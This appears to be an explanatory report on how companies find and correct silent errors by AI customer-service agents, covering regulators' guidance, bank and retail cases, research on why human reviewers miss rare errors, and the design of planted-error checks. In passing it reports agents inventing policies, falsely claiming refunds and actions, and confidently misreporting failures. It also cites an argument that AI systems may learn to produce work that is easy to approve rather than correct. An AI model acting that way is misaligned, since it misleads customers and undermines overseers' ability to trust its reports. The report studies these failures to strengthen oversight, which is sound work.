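Banks and insurers have done this with ordinary complaints for years. *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026), from their British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a firm that grouped its complaints by apparent cause every month. The firm noticed a surge on a single day and traced it to a system change that had locked customers out of their accounts. Another cluster involved no mistake by the firm, so a pattern justifies investigation but doesn't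 prove an error. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* describes a firm that compared its own data with what customers wrote on social media. Cursor might have spotted its invented login policy sooner by doing the same.

T-Tech collected some of this information without asking staff to report anything, by comparing their old replies with the AI agent's documents and records. The program that Stoianov and colleagues used for this took the claims in the replies that those sources didn't support, and sorted them by whether the gap was in the documents, the customer data or the rules for answering. Editors and developers then reviewed the findings and rewrote documents or gave the AI agent access to more records.

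This method can reveal missing knowledge before a customer complains. But an unsupported claim may be an employee's mistake, so people have to review the list. The method also starts from what staff wrote, so it would miss a false answer from the AI agent if no employee had dealt with the same question.

### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

Staff may also notice that a performance figure doesn't match what they see at work. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, had a public dispute over such a mismatch in 2025.

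Commonwealth Bank had put an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. According to MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*, the bot identified and verified callers and handled balance checks. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* adds that the bot passed callers to a specialist where appropriate and, according to the union, went live in June. In late July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank argued that it no longer needed those employees because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

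The union's members disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that members told the union calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union also accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes, and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

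In August the bank reversed the decision. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and that this error meant the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised to the 45 employees. It let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

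In that statement, the bank concedes a mistake about the jobs but doesn't mention call volumes. The union says management admitted that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had to concede that calls had risen. The rise is therefore quite likely, but the evidence for it comes from the union and press reports, not from figures the bank published.

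The bank's figure and its employees' experience could both have been accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff took 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived. The bot then finishes 2,000 calls a week that staff would have taken, but customers make 3,000 more calls than before, so staff now take 51,000. A manager who looks only at the bot's results will miss that increase.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the voice bot gave customers wrong answers, so the case is evidence about staffing figures, not silent failures. It does show how pooling staff reports works. One employee can't conclude much from an unusually busy shift, but the union heard from many employees and could contradict the bank's account. The bank would have done better to ask them itself.

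A company that cuts such jobs too early may also lose the people best able to recognise a wrong answer. Kathryn Sullivan had worked at the bank for 25 years and helped test a chatbot's responses before the bank included her in the redundancies. She chose not to return, according to ITPro.

The bank kept using AI. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of jobs had been lost at an outsourcing company that supplied the bank's chat staff.

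### Who noticed 22 silent failures

The most detailed record of how often people find errors that automatic checks miss comes from outside customer service. *When Errors Become Narratives* covers a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as nightly summaries and backups, and sends its owner the results through messaging apps. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, the owner documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed.

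In one of them, an error message ended up among the notes that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a normal digest. In the 60-day failure, the computer's security settings blocked a backup. The same settings also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

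The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks, but a person found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output as an ordinary user would and noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's had not arrived. The owner eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output, with no programming allowed.

The owner also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. None would have fully caught any of the 15, though they might have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that kind of thing. The owner added new checks after each incident and judged that they would block most repeats in 13 of the 15 cases, but this figure is not a count of repeats the checks actually stopped.

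These percentages don't transfer to a support team. They describe one system with one unusually attentive owner, who classified the incidents with help from the AI model that had helped build the system. The 22 incidents leave out every failure that nobody has noticed yet. They also leave out everything the tests caught early, which makes the tests look worse than they were. A shop's employees are also in a different position, because each sees only a small part of what the AI agent writes.

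The division of labour probably transfers to other systems, because an automated check can find only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of. People are needed to find new kinds, and once they have found one, a program can check for it every day.

### Stopping the error

Once three reports about return postage have arrived and someone has found the old page, the shop has to stop the AI agent from using it. The shop can remove the page, send all questions about return costs to staff, or switch the agent off.

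Some companies have removed only the faulty content, while others have shut the whole agent down. Woolworths removed only the old scripts that had its assistant talking about its mother. The British parcel company DPD disabled its chatbot in January 2024 after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company, according to the University of Sydney article. Who Gives A Crap also shut its agent down after the price error.

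Whether to block one topic or restrict the AI agent more widely depends mainly on whether the company knows the cause of the error. An outdated page about postage affects about four conversations a day, and staff can easily take those while someone corrects the page. If the agent is inventing policies and nobody knows why, blocking one topic gives little protection, because the agent may next invent a policy on a different topic. An agent that is paying out wrong refunds should lose access to the payment system at once, even if it keeps answering questions.

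Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), expects companies to correct their AI agents' errors quickly. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says speed is especially important when an agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers. It also says a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

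The CMA gives the example of an AI agent that ignores a shop's extended returns period when deciding on refunds. The CMA suggests changing the agent's instructions or workflow quickly. This protects future customers but doesn't help those the agent has already refused refunds.

### Finding everyone who got the wrong answer

The shop can easily find the eight people who complained about postage, but it has to search its past conversations to find the other 160.

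When an outdated document causes an error, the best place to search for affected conversations is the log of what the software retrieved. Suppose the log shows that the old page was retrieved in 210 conversations since 1 May. An employee, or a language model whose work she checks, reads the AI agent's replies and finds that 168 promised free returns, while the other 42 used the page for something else. A search for the words "free returns" would have missed any reply that made the promise in other words, such as "you won't pay a cent to send it back".

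An invented policy is harder to trace because there is no document to look for. The company can have a language model search past conversations for the same claim in other words, then read a sample of those the model did not flag. To find claims of actions that never happened, the company can run the automatic comparison with the system record on past conversations. All of these methods require saved transcripts and logs. A shop that deletes them after 30 days would have lost the first ten days of this error by day 40.

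The search also has to start from the date the error began. The FCA describes an insurer whose software had miscalculated some premiums. The insurer first planned to include only customers from the day it discovered the error, but then worked out when the error had begun and included everyone since. For the lamp shop, that date is 1 May, when the rule changed, not the date of the first complaint.

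Other firms in the FCA's examples defined the affected group too narrowly. One left out former customers without trying to contact them. Another compensated customers who had complained but chose not to look for others, although the sums were significant. In the postage example, compensating only those who complained would reach 5% of the people affected.

The same cause may have done damage elsewhere. The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require financial firms to consider whether the root cause of a complaint also affects other products or processes. At the lamp shop, staff may have copied the old page into their own emails, and a search of the AI agent's conversations would not find those emails.

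### Contacting customers and deciding what to honour

Under FCA guidance, a British financial firm that discovers a recurring problem should consider whether to compensate customers who haven't complained. The FCA doesn't require this of a lamp shop, but the shop still has to decide what to do for those customers.

Suppose 90 of the 168 customers have already returned something and paid $6 each. Repaying all of them costs $540. If the shop repays only the eight who complained, it spends $48, and the other 82 lose $6 each because they didn't complain. The remaining 78 customers haven't lost anything yet, but they need a short message with the correct price before they post a parcel.

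The shop knows who paid, so it can refund them without waiting for them to reply. If it asks customers to apply instead, some will miss the message or not bother. The FCA considers automatic inclusion more likely to reach everyone, and criticises a firm that planned to send one letter and not follow up.

Not every error justifies a payment. In another of the FCA's examples, an insurer's system charged slightly wrong prices for one day. The firm fixed the fault, told the affected customers and invited them to complain if they wished, which the regulator considered good practice. It took a different view of a firm that refused to pay any compensation below £250 without looking at who would lose out, even though $6 or £200 is a lot of money for some customers.

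It is harder to decide whether to honour what the AI agent promised. BMW Toronto honoured its chatbot's offer voluntarily, while Air Canada paid only when a tribunal ordered it to. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal analysis, warns companies not to consider only whether the chatbot had permission to make the promise. Even if it had none, a customer may have missed a deadline because of the answer, and the company may have to find out who else received it.

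Staff can start by asking what the customer would have done with the right answer. In two of the FCA's examples, firms took a similar approach, trying to put customers in the position they would have been in without the error.

The customer who sent her lamp back on day 45 did so because the AI agent had given her the old 60-day limit. With the right answer she could have returned it in time, so the shop should accept the return, which amounts to keeping the promise. If the agent had instead offered a customer an 80% discount by mistake, the right answer would have led the customer to pay full price or buy nothing, so on this test the shop could cancel the order and refund the money. The test is only a guide, because a court may still hold the company to its offer. It also doesn't account for the customer's disappointment, and the company may prefer to keep a cheap promise for goodwill.

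A manager should make this decision once for everyone affected and tell staff before the messages go out. Otherwise, employees may give customers different answers. The FCA describes a firm whose letters left customers with only its complaints helpline to call, where staff did not know about the problem.

### Fixing the cause and adding a test

Deleting the old postage page corrects this error but doesn't prevent the next one. Two days after a missing line of code was added in one place in the personal-assistant system, the owner found that it was also missing in eight others. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes three stages of fixing a fault: repair it, write a general rule that would have prevented it, and have a program enforce the rule. No fault that had reached the last stage had recurred by the end of the study.

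The lamp shop might require whoever changes a policy to list every page that mentions it. A program could then search each night for help pages that mention the policy but haven't been updated since it last changed. Some of those pages would still be correct, but a person could clear these false alarms quickly.

Before the AI agent answers questions about return costs again, the shop should add the original question to its regular tests. It should also restore the old page in a test copy of the system and check that the new test fails.

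T-Tech used its reviewers' findings to train the model. Reviewers read 674 of the AI agent's answers and found recurring mistakes, such as confusing the customer who made a referral with the friend who received it. Stoianov and colleagues turned these mistakes into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept the ten that flagged the AI agent often and significantly more often than staff. In training, they penalised the model whenever it failed one of these checks or didn't address what the customer wanted. In a test on 500 past conversations, the share of written answers with an unsupported or rule-breaking statement fell from 12.3% to 8.1%.

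However, training is slow. Updating Airbnb's models with feedback collected in spreadsheets took three months. Zhao and colleagues cut this to weeks by collecting the feedback while staff worked, but that is still too long to leave a false answer in place, so the company has to correct the document or block the topic first.

Complaints about return postage will keep arriving for some weeks after the repair from customers who chatted with the AI agent before it, so staff should record the date of the original conversation in each report. If that date falls after the repair, the agent is still getting the old answer from somewhere.

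## Why human checkers miss errors

People miss many of an AI agent's errors even when they are looking for them, as two people did when they checked the coffee brand's ordering agent. Carelessness may explain some of this, but research on luggage screening, medical images and programming suggests causes that affect careful people too. One is that an AI agent is right most of the time, so errors are rare. Staff who stop handling ordinary cases may also lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake, and some companies pay staff for closing cases rather than questioning them.

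### Rare errors are easier to overlook

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

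Many later experiments found the same thing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much readier to answer "nothing there", but they were about as good at telling a target from a harmless object as when targets were common. A leading explanation is that they want more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. The average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, since small studies tended to find larger effects than big ones.

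Professional training doesn't seem to stop people from missing what they are checking for. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that experts missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common, according to the news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

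People are also more likely to miss a type of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI agent with an overall error rate of 2% could make one particular mistake in only 0.05% of conversations.

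Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if they can. In later experiments with harder searches, letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, regular breaks and changes of task should help, but that is an inference from a laboratory study of 60 people.

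It is unclear how far these findings apply to reading transcripts. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, luggage, objects, shapes and letters, where the target is in front of the person searching. In the lamp conversation, the evidence is in the payment system rather than the transcript. The rarity of errors may well affect whether a reviewer looks there, because someone who has looked up 200 refunds and found every one in place will be tempted to skip the next.

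Reviewers also work with less feedback than many of the people in these experiments. Rarity had a larger effect when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so the effect may be weaker for them, but they may flag too much instead. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to count more items as belonging to it. A reviewer who rarely sees a false promise might likewise start treating clumsy wording as a serious error.

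### Planting known errors

A company can measure how much its reviewers miss by adding conversations with known errors to their queue. Suppose it plants 50 in a month and the reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also found 14 real errors, the conversations they read probably contained about 20. With only 50 planted errors, the real catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the company should copy them from past failures. To test supervisors, it would have to use simulated chats, because planting a false answer in a real chat would mislead a customer.

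Many countries require something similar in airports. Software inserts a fake weapon into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener it was fake as soon as she spots it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with this system detected more threats than those without it, although the system's performance data are classified.

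Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, with 50 planted targets added to 150 ordinary screens. Students found 79% of the real targets for the letter that the researchers planted more often, compared with 71% without planting. For the other letter, the rise from 67% to 70% could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted.

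Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, were more sceptical. They compared two ways of using the same amount of work: having two people examine every image, or having one person examine it and using the time saved to look at images with planted targets. The planted targets helped people find more real ones, but false alarms also rose, and Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. The experiments were small, with about 14 people doing the initial searching in each. More than four in ten images contained a planted target, far more than would be practical for a customer-service team.

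Planting errors is therefore better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. If a company plants missing refunds, its reviewers may get better at finding missing refunds, but it has little reason to expect them to get better at finding invented policies. It also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

### Trust in an AI agent that is usually right

Long before language models existed, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to monitor the system and take over when it fails, while giving them less practice at the work. Later studies found that people monitor automation less when it is reliable, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. A 2022 experiment with recruiters, cited in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that people often put in less effort as AI tools improve.

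Even people who are not complacent can check a lot and learn nothing from it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote short computer programs. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the program contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. The study produced 71 usable attempts to find these defects.

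| How far the participant got | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28, or 39%.)

Participants missed the most errors because their checks were too general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the AI agent to "check" its own work. One program added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. The supplied example might not reveal this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants had evidence of an error on the screen but misread it.

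Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Those who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the time without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could easily underrate the best ones.

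A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a program had openly failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence. If it holds up, warning staff after a public embarrassment will have little lasting effect.

Halfway through the study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had actually performed. Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. One participant, who had expected to pass all three and failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, but the result is still a reason to tell reviewers which errors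 they missed as well as counting them.

The participants were programmers looking for planted defects, not support staff, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% fixed depending on the task. But the study suggests that companies should give checkers specific instructions. For example, "Enter the payment system's reference number for the refund" is better than "Check the conversation", which invites only a general look. Checkers have to open the payment system to find the number, and they won't find one if no refund was made.

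Nobody seems to have tested that exact rule in customer service. The nearest evidence is the small study of web-browsing agents, in which people noticed more wrong answers with a checklist than with a flowchart. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related method, in which people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A reviewer could look at the payment record before reading the AI agent's message. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so some staff will probably look for ways around the extra step.

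### Lost skill and context

An employee recognises a strange refund partly because she has handled hundreds of normal ones. If the AI agent handles the normal ones, she gets less practice, and new colleagues may never learn what a normal refund looks like. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say approving an AI agent's work all day wears down the attention and skill the job requires, and the loss is worst in the rare, difficult cases where people are needed most.

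This position paper draws mostly on evidence from work other than customer service. It cites studies of lost skill and weaker critical thinking among heavy AI users, programmers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures whether support staff become worse at spotting a wrong refund.

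Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern suggests that a good checker needs to know the work, and that practice in using AI doesn't replace that knowledge. This supports half of the argument, but the study doesn't show that people lose this knowledge by supervising.

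Alibaba's separate experiment with a suggestion tool shows that AI can make good staff worse within weeks. In January and February 2024, the company randomly gave the tool to about half of 5,940 support staff with less than a year's experience. It drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and staff could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. On average, ratings rose by 0.04 points out of 5, and repeat contacts within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues then divided staff into fifths by their earlier ratings.

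| Earlier ratings | Change in rating | Change in share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | No clear change |
| Second | +0.19 | −5.1 points | No clear change |
| Middle | +0.08 | −2.1 points | No clear change |
| Fourth | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

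Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool made the best staff worse by disrupting an efficient routine. When these staff used it, they seem to have spent longer in other customers' chats before returning, and they replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat, after the tool's role had ended. Too much trust in the tool is an unlikely cause, because the best staff used its suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-performing fifth, and were more sceptical of it in a survey.

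Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. People with unusually high or low ratings one month tend to score closer to average the next, whatever tools they have. The model that Ni and colleagues describe doesn't clearly correct for this. They report similar results when they grouped staff by other measures, such as speed, which makes it less likely that regression to the mean explains the whole pattern. The experiment was also too short to test whether staff lose skill, which Ni and colleagues leave to future research.

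Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Both ideas are plausible but untested in customer service. A company could send a random 5% of ordinary chats straight to staff to keep them in practice. This would also provide a fair comparison for the AI agent's repeat-contact rate, because the two sets of chats would be equally difficult. To test whether practice protects skill, the company could give ordinary chats to a random half of its staff and compare how many planted errors each half caught six months later.

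### Pay and targets that favour closed cases

Even an employee who recognises an error may have little reason to report it if she is paid per chat, as Alibaba's supervisors are. Reviewers with a daily quota have a similar problem.

| In a 40-hour week | Reads only the text (3 minutes each) | Also checks the system record (9 minutes each) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations reviewed | 800 | 267 |
| Errors among them, at 2% | 16 | 5.3 |
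| Share of errors caught | 20% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The slower reviewer catches about a third more errors, but a manager who measures output by conversations reviewed will think the faster one does three times as much work.

Direct evidence on how pay affects the oversight of AI agents is hard to find. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards made people in a laboratory less likely to miss rare targets, so incentives probably make some difference. Mitchell and colleagues propose replacing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for good oversight, and ensuring that nobody who checks the AI agent's output benefits from approving it. A manager whose bonus depends on the resolution rate should therefore not decide which reported errors count.

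If a company paid staff for each error they reported, they could earn more by reporting trivial ones. It could instead base part of the reward on catching planted errors and deduct for false alarms, but reviewers might learn to recognise the planted conversations. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure can lose its value once it becomes a target, and that monitoring the checkers is a form of workplace surveillance. A safer first step is to count the time spent on reports as paid work.

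Evidence is mixed on whether giving staff more time for review reduces missed errors. *Errors in visual search* (2024) concludes that when targets are clearly visible, misses are almost entirely random and may be hard to reduce except by spending more time and attention. But Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which forcing people to search for longer did not reduce their misses. Extra time probably helps only if staff use it to look something up.

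### Do people still add much once automated checks are good?

Someone could conclude from this that companies should rely on software instead, since an automated check doesn't get bored and can compare every promised refund with the payment system. As the check improves, fewer errors are left for people to find.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 conversations contain 200 errors, and a reviewer who spends 9 minutes on each conversation catches 70% of the errors she encounters. If she reads conversations at random, she catches one error every 11 hours on average. If automated checks first remove 190 of the 200 errors, she catches one every 214 hours, or more than five weeks of work. The real figure might be worse, because the remaining errors would also be harder to see.

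This is a strong argument against having people read large random samples just to find errors, but a weaker one against human checking in general. The ten remaining errors may share a cause, such as an outdated page, so finding one could lead staff to the other nine and to a new automated check. Some customers also bring evidence of errors to frontline staff, who then don't have to search for them. In the personal-assistant system, a person found most of the silent failures despite thousands of automatic tests.

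Mitchell and colleagues discuss a broader version of the objection, that better-trained AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that companies often train AI systems on people's approval, so when tired people approve too readily, the system may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct. Similarly, if a company adjusts an automated grader until it agrees with reviewers who miss false promises, the grader may learn to miss them too.

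A company could run a trial to find out whether human reviewers catch errors in its own service that automated checks miss. It would give reviewers access to the system record and a random sample of conversations that had passed every automated check. It would spend the same amount on having a second, independent language model check the same conversations. To establish what had really happened, it would trace each promise through its systems and ask the customers. The important figures would be how many errors only the reviewers found, and how many of those were of a kind that no existing check covered.

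If reviewers found almost nothing extra over several months that included policy changes and a new version of the AI agent, the company could reasonably move most of them to other work. If they kept finding new kinds of error, even a few a month, their work could be worth far more than you would guess from the number of errors. No study of customer service seems to have made this comparison yet.
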